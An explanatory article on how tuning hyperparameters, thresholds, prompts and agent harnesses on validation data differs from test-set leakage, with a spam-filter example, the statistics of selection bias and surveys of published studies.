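# Tuning hyperparameters and thresholds on validation data, and when it becomes test leakage

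## What are training, validation and test sets for?

Machine learning makes programs by fitting them to examples. The fitted program, called a model, is useful only if it also works on new examples, so practitioners keep some of their labelled data out of the fitting and score the model on that part. They also use data kept out of training to choose between versions of a model, which is called tuning. Both uses are accepted, but using the same data for both is a form of test leakage, because a version picked for its high score on one set of examples tends to score higher there than on others. The usual rule, "never touch the test set", makes the line between leakage and normal tuning look easier to draw than it is.

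Hardt (2025) writes in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that machine learning depends on "one simple trick", which is to split the data in two, do anything with the training part, and rank models on the test part. The validation set is a third part, set aside for tuning.

### One spam filter from start to finish

Suppose a developer has 10,000 e-mails, each labelled by a person as spam or legitimate. The developer shuffles them and puts 6,000 into a training set, 2,000 into a validation set and 2,000 into a test set. The proportions are partly a matter of taste. For a two-way split, *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (Raschka, 2018) gives two thirds to one third as typical and 90/10 as common for large datasets. Shuffling alone can leave the classes in different proportions in each set. In Raschka's example, a dataset of 150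 iris flowers has 50 from each of three species, but the training set ends up with 38, 28 and 34. Drawing from each class separately, which is called stratification, prevents this.

The filter has a number, called a weight, for every word. It adds up the weights of the words in a message and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights to give known spam high scores and legitimate mail low ones. Values set by training are called the model's parameters.

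Accuracy on the 6,000 training messages would be a poor measure of the filter's quality. The filter has thousands of adjustable weights, so it can learn to classify nearly all of those messages correctly by relying on coincidences, such as an unusual surname that appears in one piece of spam. The common remedy is to penalize large weights. The strength of the penalty is a hyperparameter, a setting fixed before or outside training. It can't be learned in training, because the weakest penalty always fits the training messages best.

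So the developer tries five strengths. A complete set of hyperparameter values is called a configuration, which here is just one number. Training on the same 6,000 messages with each configuration gives five different filters. Suppose they classify 93.1%, 94.6%, 95.2%, 94.9% and 92.8% of the 2,000 validation messages correctly. The third does best, classifying six more messages correctly than the fourth.

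The last choice is the decision threshold, the score above which the filter treats a message as spam. Until now it has been 0.5, which is only a default. Losing a job offer in the junk folder is worse than reading one more advertisement, so the developer tries higher thresholds on the validation messages and settles on 0.6, which loses fewer legitimate messages and leaves accuracy at 95.2%.

Once everything is fixed, the developer runs the filter on the test set for the first time. It gets 1,894 of the 2,000 messages right, or 94.7%. The developer should report this figure rather than the 95.2%, because the filter was chosen for that higher score, and the best score among several candidates is too high on average. This excess is called selection bias, and its size is worked out in a later section.

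A developer can pick the best model using inaccurate validation scores, as long as the scores rank the models correctly. Raschka gives the example of three models with accuracies of 75%, 70% and 65%. If a faulty scoring method takes ten percentage points off each, the order stays the same and the developer still picks the right model. Reporting that model's accuracy requires the actual figure, however, and 65% would be badly wrong.

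A three-way split works well with 10,000 messages, but with 500, a validation set of 100 is too small to separate filters whose scores differ by a point or two. The standard solution is k-fold cross-validation. The developer sets 100 messages aside for the final test and divides the other 400 into, for example, five folds of 80. For each penalty strength, the developer trains five times, each time leaving out a different fold and scoring the result on it. The average of the five scores is the validation score for that strength, so all 400 messages contribute to it. Comparing five strengths this way takes 25 training runs instead of five. The developer then trains once more on all 400 messages with the best-scoring strength.

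Cross-validation makes better use of scarce data, but its error bars are hard to estimate. Any two of the five training sets share 240 of their 320 messages, so the five scores are not independent. *Clever Methods of Overfitting*, a catalogue of ways to get misleadingly good results, lists putting ordinary confidence intervals on these scores as one of them. Fleuret's deep-learning lecture *Proper evaluation protocols* cites a 2004 proof by Bengio and Grandvalet that no estimator of the variance of cross-validation is unbiased for all distributions of data. A test set is still needed after averaging over folds, because the winning configuration was chosen for its score on those 400 messages.

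### How far off can a test score be?

Test accuracy is an unbiased estimate of the filter's true accuracy if the filter is final before anyone looks at the test messages and those messages are independent draws from the mail it will face in use. Let p be the true accuracy, meaning the share of all such mail the filter would classify correctly. The filter then has probability p of classifying each test message correctly, so the expected test accuracy is also p. This means that, averaged over many test sets, the estimate would be neither too high nor too low.

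Any single test set can still be lucky or unlucky. The typical size of the error, the standard error, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where the developer puts in the observed accuracy for the unknown p. At 80% accuracy it comes to 1.3 percentage points with 1,000 examples and 0.4 with 10,000. Ten times the data buys only about a threefold gain in precision. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly two standard errors either side. For the spam filter, with 94.7% on 2,000 messages, the standard error is 0.5 points and the interval runs from 93.7% to 95.7%. So the half-point drop from the validation score could easily be chance, and one such comparison can't show how much of it is selection bias.

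Large errors in measured accuracy are very unlikely. Lecture slides from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute give the example of a model that scores 80% on 1,000 examples. They use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent draws falls far from its expected value. A model with a true accuracy of 70% would have at most about a two-in-a-billion chance of scoring that high. The slides add that the argument doesn't hold for the training set, because the model was built from those examples and its results on them are no longer independent. The same problem affects the validation set once the developer has used it to choose a filter, though the filter depends much less on those messages.

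The formula also assumes that the test examples are independent, and they often aren't. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of testing language models, computes standard errors on DROP, a reading-comprehension test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent, but 1.34 points after allowing for the way questions on the same passage tend to go right or wrong together. A spam test set full of near-copies of a few mass mailings would have the same problem.

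Test scores can also be imprecise when the event being predicted is rare. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, re-examined a published model for predicting civil wars whose test data contained just 11 outbreaks. The model's reported score was 0.85, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They calculated a 95% interval of 0.66 to 0.95 for that score.

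A standard error of this kind applies to only one fitted model. According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, it doesn't indicate whether the method would do well again if re-run on new data. Fleuret trained the same image classifier 100 times on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, changing only the random starting weights. The error rates ranged from 0.82% to 1.3%, with a median of 1.0%. A researcher who published the best of these 100 results would have used the test set to choose a model, even without tuning anything in the usual sense.

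### A set's name and its role

Suppose the spam developer is disappointed by 94.7%, tries two more penalty strengths, runs both new filters on the test file and keeps the one that scores 95.3%. The file is still called "test", but the developer has used it to choose a filter, so it is now a validation set and the developer has no test set left. Conversely, some benchmarks release labels only for a file called "validation", and researchers publish their scores on it, so it serves as a test set.

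Researchers use the word "validation" inconsistently. In medicine, validating a tool normally means confirming that the finished tool works, which machine-learning researchers call testing. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2020), in *Inconsistency in the use of the term "validation"*, reviewed 201 papers on deep learning for diagnosis from medical images. In 118 of them (58.7%) "validation" meant tuning, in 74 (36.8%) it meant the final test, and in nine it meant both. A "validation accuracy of 95%" in this literature might therefore be a clean estimate from a final test or the highest score found during tuning, and readers have to check the methods section to find out which. Sixty-eight of the papers had no held-out test set.

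A dataset's role can also change while its name stays the same. In research on language processing, the validation set is usually called the development set. Researchers used to compare versions of a new model on it and reserve the test set for confirming the main result. van der Goot (2021), in *We Need to Talk About train-dev-test Splits*, argues that neural networks changed this. Researchers began to score a network on the development set after every pass through the training data and keep the network from the best-scoring pass. This made the development set part of training and its scores too optimistic for comparing versions, so researchers moved the comparisons to the test set. In a sample of 100 papers from the 2010 and 2020 meetings of the field's main conference, half of the 2010 papers evaluated fewer than four new models on test data, compared with a quarter of the 2020 papers.

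Van der Goot proposes a fourth part, a "tune" set, for picking the best training pass. In trials with two sentence parsers on nine datasets, it made no significant difference to final test accuracy. Its benefit is that the development set is again suitable for comparing versions of a model, which reduces the need to compare them on the test set.

### Leakage in general, and leakage through selection

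Tuning on the test set is one member of a larger family of errors. Kapoor and Narayanan define leakage as a spurious relationship between a model's inputs and the thing it predicts, one that arises from how researchers collected, sampled or processed the data. The relationship is absent from the world the model is meant for, so the measured performance is usually too high. They sort the errors into eight types, which the spam filter can illustrate:

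| Type of leakage | A version of it in the spam filter |
|---|---|
| No test set | The developer reports accuracy on the training messages |
| Preprocessing on training and test data together | The developer fills in missing sender details with averages over all 10,000 messages |
| Feature selection on training and test data together | The developer keeps the 500 words that best separate spam from other mail across all 10,000 messages |
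| Duplicates | Copies of one message sit in both the training and the test file |
| Illegitimate features | One input records whether the recipient later moved the message to the junk folder |
| Temporal leakage | The filter trains on March's mail and the test set holds February's |
| Non-independence | Messages from the same sender fall on both sides of the split, though the filter is meant for new senders |
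| Sampling bias | The test file leaves out the messages that were hard to label |

These errors are common. Kapoor and Narayanan gathered 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage in 294 papers, a total they call a lower bound. Their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, gave 329 papers, and Princeton University's web page of the same name listed 648 papers in 30 fields by May 2024. Kapoor and Narayanan also checked 12 papers on civil-war prediction in detail. The four that claimed complex models beat decades-old logistic regression were the only ones with leakage, and correcting the errors removed almost all of the advantage.

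None of these totals measures how often researchers tune on test data. The taxonomy covers such tuning only under its broadest heading, a lack of clean separation between training and test data. The closest separate entry is feature selection, which nine of the 41 reviews on the Princeton list report. Other writers do name tuning on test data. For example, *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, lists "tuning hyperparameters on test-set performance" among the ways held-out samples contaminate a model.

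There is some reason to treat leakage through selection separately, because the information takes a different route from other kinds of leakage. When copies of test messages are in the training file, training can store the answers in the weights. The same thing happens on a larger scale when a language model's training text includes a benchmark's answers. Preprocessing fitted on all the data puts traces of the test set into the model's inputs. In each of these cases, a single training run is enough to do the harm, and inspecting the data or the code can in principle reveal it. With leakage through selection, the training data may contain nothing from the test set, and information about the test set gets in only when a person or program compares test scores and keeps the best version.

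Choosing one filter out of five reveals at most log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, of information about the messages used for the choice, whereas a duplicated message can reveal its own label outright. Five comparisons on a large test set may shift the reported accuracy by less than its standard error, but five thousand, each building on the last, could shift it by more. Whether the shift matters also depends on what the score is for, since a score too flattering to quote to a customer may still rank two filters correctly. The practical question is therefore how much information about the reporting set can enter the choices before the score becomes misleading for its purpose.

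## Which choices may be made on validation data?

A developer may make almost any choice on validation data, as long as the score quoted at the end comes from other data. Most mistakes happen because somebody made a choice without counting it as one. The usual order of work is:

1. Split the data into training, validation and test sets before seeing any results.
2. Fix the metric, which is the number that decides which model is better, and the search space, which is the list of hyperparameters to vary and the range for each.
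3. Train one model per configuration on the training set and score each on the validation set.
4. Select the configuration with the best validation score, or apply some other rule written down in advance.
5. If more data would help, train again with that configuration on the training and validation sets combined.
6. Score the result on the test set once and report the number, whatever it is.

For the spam filter, step 5 would mean training on 8,000 messages instead of 6,000. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, describe this refit as customary. Tennenholtz, Zahavy and Mannor (2018), in *Train on Validation*, call it the most common way to get more out of scarce data, but warn of optimistic bias. The bias appears if someone then scores the refitted filter on the validation messages, which are now training messages. Refitting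 doesn't bias the test score. The main drawback is that the developer has only the test set left to check that the new filter is as good as the one selected. The threshold of 0.6 suited the old filter's scores and may suit the new filter's less well.

Tennenholtz and colleagues propose, as a compromise, adding each validation example to the training set with some small probability and still selecting on the whole validation set. This can favour some settings unfairly. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels an image by looking at the k most similar training images, so with k = 1 it labels every shared image correctly because the most similar training image is the image itself. On handwritten digits, though, the best k stayed the same no matter how much of the validation set they shared, up to half. Their proof covers only algorithms whose results barely change when one training example changes.

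### Grid, random and Bayesian search

Developers commonly do step 3 in one of three ways. Suppose the developer tunes the penalty strength and the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In grid search, the developer picks, say, five values of each and trains a model with each of the 25 combinations. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of hyperparameters, and ten hyperparameters with five values each make almost ten million.

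Random search draws each configuration at random from the allowed ranges. With 25 runs it tries 25 different penalty strengths instead of five, which helps a lot if the penalty matters and the learning rate hardly does. Bayesian optimization fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to predict the validation score of untried configurations. It then tries one where the prediction is high or very uncertain, updates the model and repeats. It usually needs fewer runs than the other two.

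All three kinds of search are legitimate, but their results depend partly on chance. Bouthillier and colleagues repeated each kind 20 times with up to 200 trials per search, holding everything else fixed and, for grid search, shifting the grid slightly each time. The final scores varied about as much as they do when only a network's random starting weights change. A second researcher who follows the same procedure should therefore expect a somewhat different winning configuration.

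### Training length

Developers save copies of a neural network's weights, called checkpoints, as it goes through the training data many times. Accuracy on new data often rises and then falls as the network starts to rely on coincidences in the training data. Early stopping ends training once the validation score stops improving, and checkpoint selection keeps the checkpoint with the best validation score. Both amount to tuning the length of training as a hyperparameter.

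Early stopping increases the number of models compared on validation data. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) tried 50 configurations of a sentence sentiment classifier. Each could train for up to 50 passes over the data and stopped early after ten passes without improvement. Most papers would describe this as 50 trials, but up to 2,500 versions of the network were compared on the validation set. Neighbouring checkpoints are very similar, so the effective number of comparisons is well below 2,500, though still above 50.

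### Choices that people forget to count

**Random seed.** The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Fleuret's 100 digit classifiers differ in error rate only because of their seeds. A developer may train 20 copies and deploy the one with the best validation score, because the deployed weights keep whatever real advantage they have. But the seed won't help anyone else, since it gives an unrelated network after a refit or with slightly different data. The best of 20 runs is therefore poor evidence about the method, which is why Fleuret puts "seed selection" on his list of ways to cheat.

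**Preprocessing and feature selection.** Developers should include these decisions in the hyperparameter search. When Dodge and colleagues tuned a logistic regression on the same sentences, their search space included whether to drop common words, whether to count word pairs and triples, and how to weight the counts. For the spam filter, the number of words to keep is also a hyperparameter. The developer must choose the words themselves from the training messages alone, and choose them again in every fold when using cross-validation.

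**Data filtering.** It is ordinary tuning to delete doubtful messages from the training set and keep the deletion if validation accuracy rises. But deleting such messages from the validation set raises the score only because the filter no longer has to classify them.

**Ensemble weights.** Developers often average the scores of several models and give the better ones more weight. If they fit those weights to validation labels, they are training on the validation set. This does little harm with three models, because only two weights are free to vary, but it can do a lot of harm with a hundred.

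**The metric** has to be chosen in step 2. If a developer calculates eight metrics and reports the one on which the new filter wins, an untouched test set offers no protection, because the developer makes this choice after the test.

**The decision to stop.** Fleuret also lists "early evaluation stopping", which means publishing as soon as a result looks good without asking why. People look for bugs after a bad score but stop after a good one, so bugs that raise scores tend to go unnoticed.

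### Language models: everything around the weights

Developers who use a large language model often train nothing. They write a prompt, sometimes with a few worked examples, and set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. They also write a rule that extracts the final answer from the model's text. An agent, which is a model that carries out tasks in several steps, also needs tools, memory and control code, which researchers call a harness or scaffold. All of these are hyperparameters, because they are set outside training and change the score. Even a parsing rule can lower the score if it accepts "B" but rejects "(B)" when B is the right answer.

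Around 2020, researchers reported that language models could learn a task from a handful of examples. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, objected that these researchers had used many more labelled examples to choose their prompts. They tested nine models, up to the largest GPT-3, on 41 kinds of fact, such as people's birthplaces, with about 12 candidate prompts for each kind. When they chose the prompt using only five examples, accuracy was 5 to 7 points lower than with the prompt that did best on held-out data. For the largest model, cross-validation on the five examples found the best prompt 21% of the time, compared with 9% for a random pick.

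Some of that gap is probably selection bias, since Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt and scored it on the same held-out questions. They found a similar gap in ADAPET, a method that trains a model on 32 examples. ADAPET averaged 73.0 over eight tasks when the checkpoint and one other setting were chosen using those 32 examples, and 77.2 with the settings that scored best on validation data. The lower average is below the published scores of two older methods that ADAPET had appeared to beat.

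These models are long out of date, but the rule that Perez and colleagues proposed is still good. Any labelled example that influenced any decision, including how to word the prompt, counts as a validation example.

Software now does much of the prompt writing, and some of its gains on the tuning data carry over to new data. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) followed 17 automatically edited prompts, whose accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation data and 5.2 on test data. A gap is to be expected, because the optimizer was given the validation examples it got wrong. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a search on just 24 validation tasks raised an agent's score from 0.702 to 0.781 on 500 test tasks that shared no topic with them, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks.

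With a small development set, though, choosing between two good prompts is close to a coin toss. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two sets of prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right but differed by 8.34 points on 120 held-out examples. At that accuracy, the standard error on 24 examples is nearly ten points, so the development set was too small to reliably show the difference.

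*One prompt is not enough* (2026) uses the term "prompt hacking" for publishing only the best prompt's score. It studies embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that software can compare their meanings. For most of the models, the published score was higher than the median the study obtained over a range of plausible prompts. Developers may not have intended this, since reporting the score of whichever prompt worked best during development produces the same pattern.

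### Agents tuned on the benchmark they report

Agent research has been slower to adopt separate test sets. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) examined 17 agent benchmarks and found that seven had no held-out set and no stated plan for one. Only five had, or planned, a held-out set suited to what the benchmark was meant to measure. On WebArena, which has 812 tasks on copies of real websites, the leading agent scored 35.8%, over ten points ahead of the next. Its developers had written fixed procedures for the benchmark's own tasks. For example, the agent opened a user's profile on the Reddit copy by adding a particular ending to the web address, which would fail if the site changed its address format. Kapoor and colleagues consider this reasonable because the developers aimed to handle tasks known in advance, but it makes the score misleading for anyone who wants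 an agent for other websites.

Programs can now rewrite the harness automatically, which makes this kind of tuning much faster. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) had a model read the records of earlier attempts and propose new harness code. In one experiment, they searched and reported results on the same 89 command-line tasks, TerminalBench-2. They disclose this and call it "standard practice", arguing that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split. Their harness solved 76.4% of the tasks, against 74.7% for the hand-built one they started from. The difference is less than two tasks, and the search used those same tasks to choose the winner, so this is very weak evidence of a better harness. Their text-classification experiment is more convincing. The chosen harness averaged 73.1% on nine datasets that the search had never used, against 70.2% for the best rival.

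Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, did split a repaired version of the 89 tasks into 45 for the search, 10 for selection and 34 for the final test, though they used a different search program. Averaged over three models, the score on the 34 test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the search. Each task counts for about three points, so a small gain could have gone unnoticed, but there is no sign of a large one.

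Even when a benchmark is split, a harness can raise its score by exploiting quirks of the benchmark. In *Harness-Delta Attribution*, Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied why harnesses had improved on their search tasks. They disabled any code or instructions that exploited such quirks and measured how far the score fell. To measure the effect of extra computing time, they also gave the original harness as much as the new one used. Across 21 cases with clear gains, quirks accounted for 54% of the improvement on average and extra computing time for 14%.

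In one multiple-choice mathematics benchmark, 21 of the 35 search questions included an option saying that another option is correct but a stronger result can be proved, and that option was always the right answer. All three search programs that Ding and colleagues tested found this pattern. The test questions had the same flaw. With its new harness, the smallest model correctly answered all 53 test questions containing that option, but only 22 of the other 71. Choosing harnesses by validation score instead of search score helped in 10 of 16 cases and hurt in 6. A validation set guards against lucky results on particular questions, but it can't expose a flaw present throughout the benchmark.

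*HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that tune harnesses, has fixed development, validation and test splits and limits how much feedback the model gets from each. Its rules make step 1 of the procedure mandatory instead of leaving it to each entrant.

### Equal budgets and honest reporting

Inventors usually tune a new method more than its baselines because they care about it more. The comparison then partly measures tuning effort. Dodge and colleagues showed this by trying 50 random configurations of each of their two sentiment classifiers. Logistic regression had the higher expected validation accuracy for budgets of up to about ten trials, but the neural network overtook it with more, so either could win a published comparison depending on when the researcher stopped tuning.

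If the method with the smaller tuning budget wins, the result is still valid, since more tuning would only have helped that method. If the method with the larger budget wins, nobody can tell whether the method or the extra tuning was responsible. Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because years of experience may already have narrowed the sensible hyperparameter range for a popular method, and a trial may take far more compute for one method than for another.

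The same applies to language models. *Optimization before Evaluation* (2026) found that optimizing the prompt separately for each model changed which models ranked highest, although it ran each optimization only once. For agents, the baseline should also get as many attempts as the method it is compared with. When Wang and colleagues allowed five attempts per task and no access to the answer checks, the evolved harnesses averaged 67.4%, while running the original harness five times and letting the model pick its best attempt gave 72.3%.

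To judge a comparison, readers need to know the search space, the number of trials (including abandoned ones), how the winner was chosen and how much scores varied across seeds. Dodge and colleagues checked 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference and found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

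They also proposed a way to report a whole search, called expected validation performance. It estimates the best validation score that a researcher could expect after n random trials:

E[best of n] = Σ v · (P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ)

The sum runs over the observed scores v, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or lower. The bracket is the probability that the best of n draws is exactly v. Suppose the spam filter's five scores (92.8, 93.1, 94.6, 94.9 and 95.2) had come from random search. The formula gives an expected best score of 94.1 for one trial (the average), 94.6 for two and 95.1 for five. A reader with time for only two trials can therefore see what score to expect without any extra training.

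The five-trial figure is lower than the 95.2 the search reached, because the formula allows the same trial to be drawn twice. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the estimate is biased, found that it tends to be too low, and derived an unbiased replacement. Both estimates describe validation scores, so neither can replace an evaluation on test data.

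Reporting the spread across several seeds is better than reporting one seed, but it misses much of the variation. Bouthillier and colleagues varied one source of randomness at a time on five tasks. Changing which examples were in the data moved the scores most, and changing the starting weights generally produced less than half as much variance. In their simulations, researchers who compared two methods by a single run each missed about 75% of the real improvements and announced a false one about 10% of the time. They recommend running both methods on many random splits and accepting the new one only if it wins often enough, and they suggest a threshold of 75% of the time. Ideally the tuning would be repeated for every split, but this took 1,070 hours in their tests, against 21 hours for tuning once and varying everything else. The faster version was still much better than the usual practice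 of varying only the starting weights.

### A checklist

These uses of validation data are legitimate without qualification:

- ranking configurations, checkpoints, prompts or harnesses in order to pick one
- deciding when to stop training
- choosing preprocessing steps, features and filters for the training data
- finding bugs and failed training runs
- publishing validation scores that are labelled as such, with the number of trials behind them
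- adding the validation data to the training set once all the choices are final

These are legitimate only if a separate test set follows, with the metric already fixed:

- telling users what accuracy to expect from the winner
- claiming that one tuned method beats another
- presenting the best of several seeds or prompts as a result
- fitting ensemble weights or a decision threshold and then quoting the performance they give
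- letting a person or program read individual validation errors and write new prompts or code in response
- searching until the score reaches a target and then announcing that the model meets it

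## Why does the best validation score overstate performance?

The winning spam filter classified 95.2% of the validation messages correctly, but part of that score was probably luck. A validation score is a filter's true accuracy plus an error that depends on which messages landed in the validation set. For a filter picked in advance, the error is about as likely to be positive as negative. But the developer kept the filter with the highest score, and a positive error makes a filter more likely to have the highest score. If the five filters were equally accurate and their errors independent, the highest score would exceed the filters' true accuracy about 31 times out of 32.

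### How large can the bias get?

Let μᵢ be the true accuracy of configuration i, mᵢ its validation score and εᵢ the error, which averages zero over many possible validation sets:

mᵢ = μᵢ + εᵢ

Call the configuration with the highest score w and the truly best one b. By definition m_w is at least as high as m_b. Averaged over validation sets, m_b equals μ_b, because b doesn't depend on the scores. And no configuration is better than b, so

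E[m_w] ≥ μ_b ≥ E[μ_w]

The difference between the left and right ends is the selection bias. It disappears only if the best configuration scores highest on every validation set. Tsamardinos, Greasidou and colleagues (2017) give a similar proof in *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* and list what determines the size of the bias: the number of configurations, the correlation between their scores, the sample size and how much better the best configuration is than the rest.

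The bias is the average error of the winner, so it can't exceed the average of the largest error. If the errors follow normal distributions with standard deviation s, the largest of N errors averages at most

s√(2 ln N)

*Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) has a short proof. For any positive number t, exp(t · max ε) is one of the N terms exp(tεᵢ), so it is no larger than their sum. Each term has an expected value of at most exp(s²t²/2), a property of the normal distribution, so the sum has an expected value of at most N · exp(s²t²/2). Jensen's inequality puts exp(t · E[max ε]) below the same limit. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

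E[max ε] ≤ (ln N)/t + s²t/2

and t = √(2 ln N)/s makes the right-hand side as small as possible, which produces the bound. The proof never assumes that the errors are independent. It does assume that the developer fixed the list of configurations before seeing any scores, and the bias can be larger when each new attempt depends on earlier results.

The bound grows very slowly with N, the number of configurations. Doubling the bound requires raising N to the fourth power, for example from 100 to 100 million. Quadrupling the number of validation examples halves the bound, because s halves.

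### A hundred equally good configurations

Suppose a developer tries 100 configurations that all have a true accuracy of 80% and scores them on 1,000 validation examples. The standard error of each score is 1.26 points, so the bound limits the winner's expected excess to 3.8 points. If the errors are independent and normal, the expected maximum is 2.51 standard errors, or about 3.2 points. The winner would then score around 83.2% on average, even though it is no better than the other configurations.

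The table repeats the calculation for other search sizes. Its second column agrees to within 0.01 with an approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024).

| Configurations | Expected largest error, in standard errors | Excess if errors are independent | Excess if errors correlate at 0.9 |
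|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.9 points | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.2 points | 1.0 points |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 4.1 points | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.9 points | 1.5 points |

The last column is usually closer to what happens in practice, because all the configurations are scored on the same validation examples and tend to get the same ones wrong. A validation set with many easy messages raises every score. This shared effect doesn't change how the configurations rank, and it averages to zero over validation sets.

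*The graph alignment problem* (2024) shows the algebra for equally correlated normal variables. If every pair of errors has correlation ρ, each error can be written as

εᵢ = s√ρ · z₀ + s√(1 − ρ) · zᵢ

where z₀ is the same for all configurations and the zᵢ are independent. Taking the maximum favours only the second part, so the excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.9 the factor is 0.32, and 3.2 points become 1.0.

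A developer can estimate the correlation between two classifiers by counting the examples that one gets right and the other gets wrong. If both have true accuracy p and their correlation is ρ, the expected share of such examples is 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ). At 80% accuracy, uncorrelated classifiers would differ on about 320 of 1,000 examples, and classifiers correlated at 0.9 on about 32. Classifiers trained with neighbouring penalty strengths may well differ on fewer than that.

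Real differences between configurations reduce the bias further, so the bias is largest when the configurations are equally good. For example, if two equally good configurations have scores with independent errors and a standard error of 1.26 points, the winner's score is on average 0.7 points too high. If one is truly 2 points better, the excess falls to 0.4 points. With a 5-point lead it is only about 0.01 points, because the better configuration nearly always wins, even without a lucky score.

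For the spam filter, the standard error is about 0.5 points. If five equally good filters had independent errors, the best score would be too high by 0.6 points on average. With a correlation of 0.9, the excess would be under 0.2 points, and two of the five filters scored too low to add to it. Most of the half-point drop from 95.2% to 94.7% therefore probably came from random differences between the two sets of messages, not from selecting the filter with the best score.

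### Tuning on pure noise

Small samples can make the bias very large. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) simulated data like those cancer researchers get from measuring gene activity. Each dataset had 40 samples, 20 from each of two classes, with 6,000 measurements per sample. The measurements were random numbers unrelated to the class, so no classifier could have a true error rate below 50%.

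They tuned two classifiers on at least 1,000 such datasets. The shrunken-centroid classifier assigns a sample to the class whose average profile is nearer, and its one hyperparameter controls how many genes it uses. They chose this hyperparameter by 10-fold cross-validation. The other classifier, a support vector machine, fits a boundary between the classes. They tuned two of its hyperparameters by leave-one-out cross-validation, where each fold is a single sample. To measure the true error, they tested every tuned classifier on 20,000 new samples.

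| | Shrunken centroids | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average cross-validation error of the winner | 37.8% | 41.7% |
| Average true error | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Datasets where the winner's cross-validation error was below 30% | 18.5% | 22.2% |

About one time in five, a researcher would have had a classifier with an apparent accuracy above 70% and no predictive ability. With 40 samples and a 50% error rate, the standard error is 7.9 points if the predictions are independent, so a bias of 12.2 points is about what you would expect from the best of ten independent attempts.

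Varma and Simon kept the sample size at 40, while Tsamardinos and colleagues varied it from 20 to 1,000 in simulations with 50 to 2,000 configurations. The best-scoring configuration's cross-validated accuracy was up to 17 points too high at the smallest sample sizes, and this bias fell towards zero as the sample size grew. On nine real datasets with 610 configurations, the bias was clear at 100 samples or fewer and close to zero at 500.

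Cross-validation also has a bias that understates performance. Five-fold cross-validation scores models trained on only 80% of the data, and the final model, trained on all of it, is usually a little better. When few configurations are compared and the learning curve is steep, this bias can cancel or outweigh the selection bias. Nobody can tell in advance which will be larger, so the opposing bias isn't a reason to trust the best configuration's score.

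### Bias compared with the gaps between algorithms

The 12-point bias came from 40 samples of noise, so it doesn't show that tuning does any harm on real data. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested whether it does by tuning the two hyperparameters of a kernel ridge regression classifier on 13 standard datasets. Most of the datasets had a few hundred training examples, and none had more than 60 input features.

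They compared two ways of estimating its error rate. In the "external" protocol, they tuned once on all the data, fixed the hyperparameters and then ran 10-fold cross-validation. Each fold had therefore already influenced the hyperparameters before it was scored, even though the weights were trained without it. In the "internal" protocol, they tuned again inside every fold, using only that fold's training data. They repeated the comparison 100 times per dataset, or 20 times for the two larger ones.

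The external protocol gave a lower error rate on all 13 datasets. The difference ranged from 0.02 to 1.19 points, with a median of 0.2, and was statistically significant on 11. The differences that researchers publish are similarly small. Cawley and Talbot also compared kernel ridge regression with two other algorithms, tuning all three properly. On seven of the 13 datasets, the bias from external tuning was larger than the gap between the best and worst of the three.

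A biased tuning protocol can also make one method falsely appear better than others. Researchers who used these datasets often tuned on the first five of the 100 splits and applied the median hyperparameter values to all of them. When Cawley and Talbot tuned kernel ridge regression this way and two other methods properly, kernel ridge regression performed significantly better than both. When they tuned all three properly, they found no significant difference.

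Using the same biased procedure for every algorithm doesn't solve the problem either. The median shortcut favoured kernel ridge regression significantly more than one of its rivals on five datasets. The shortcut helps most where tuning is least reliable, so it hides a weakness that the comparison should reveal. Not all of the advantage comes from leakage, because the shortcut still gave lower error rates in a simulation with completely separate data for every split. The median of five tuning runs is more stable than the result of a single run, which is a real improvement, but a user who tunes only once won't get it.

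### Nested cross-validation

With only 500 e-mails, a separate test set of 100 has a standard error of about two points. Nested cross-validation avoids this by giving every message a turn in the test set. It repeats the earlier small-data procedure, 100 messages for testing and 400 for tuning, five times over. With 20 penalty strengths it works like this:

1. Divide the 500 messages into five outer folds of 100.
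2. Put the first outer fold away and divide the other 400 messages into five inner folds of 80.
3. For each of the 20 strengths, train five times, leaving out a different inner fold each time, and average the five scores. This takes 100 fits.
4. Train once more on all 400 messages with the best-scoring strength.
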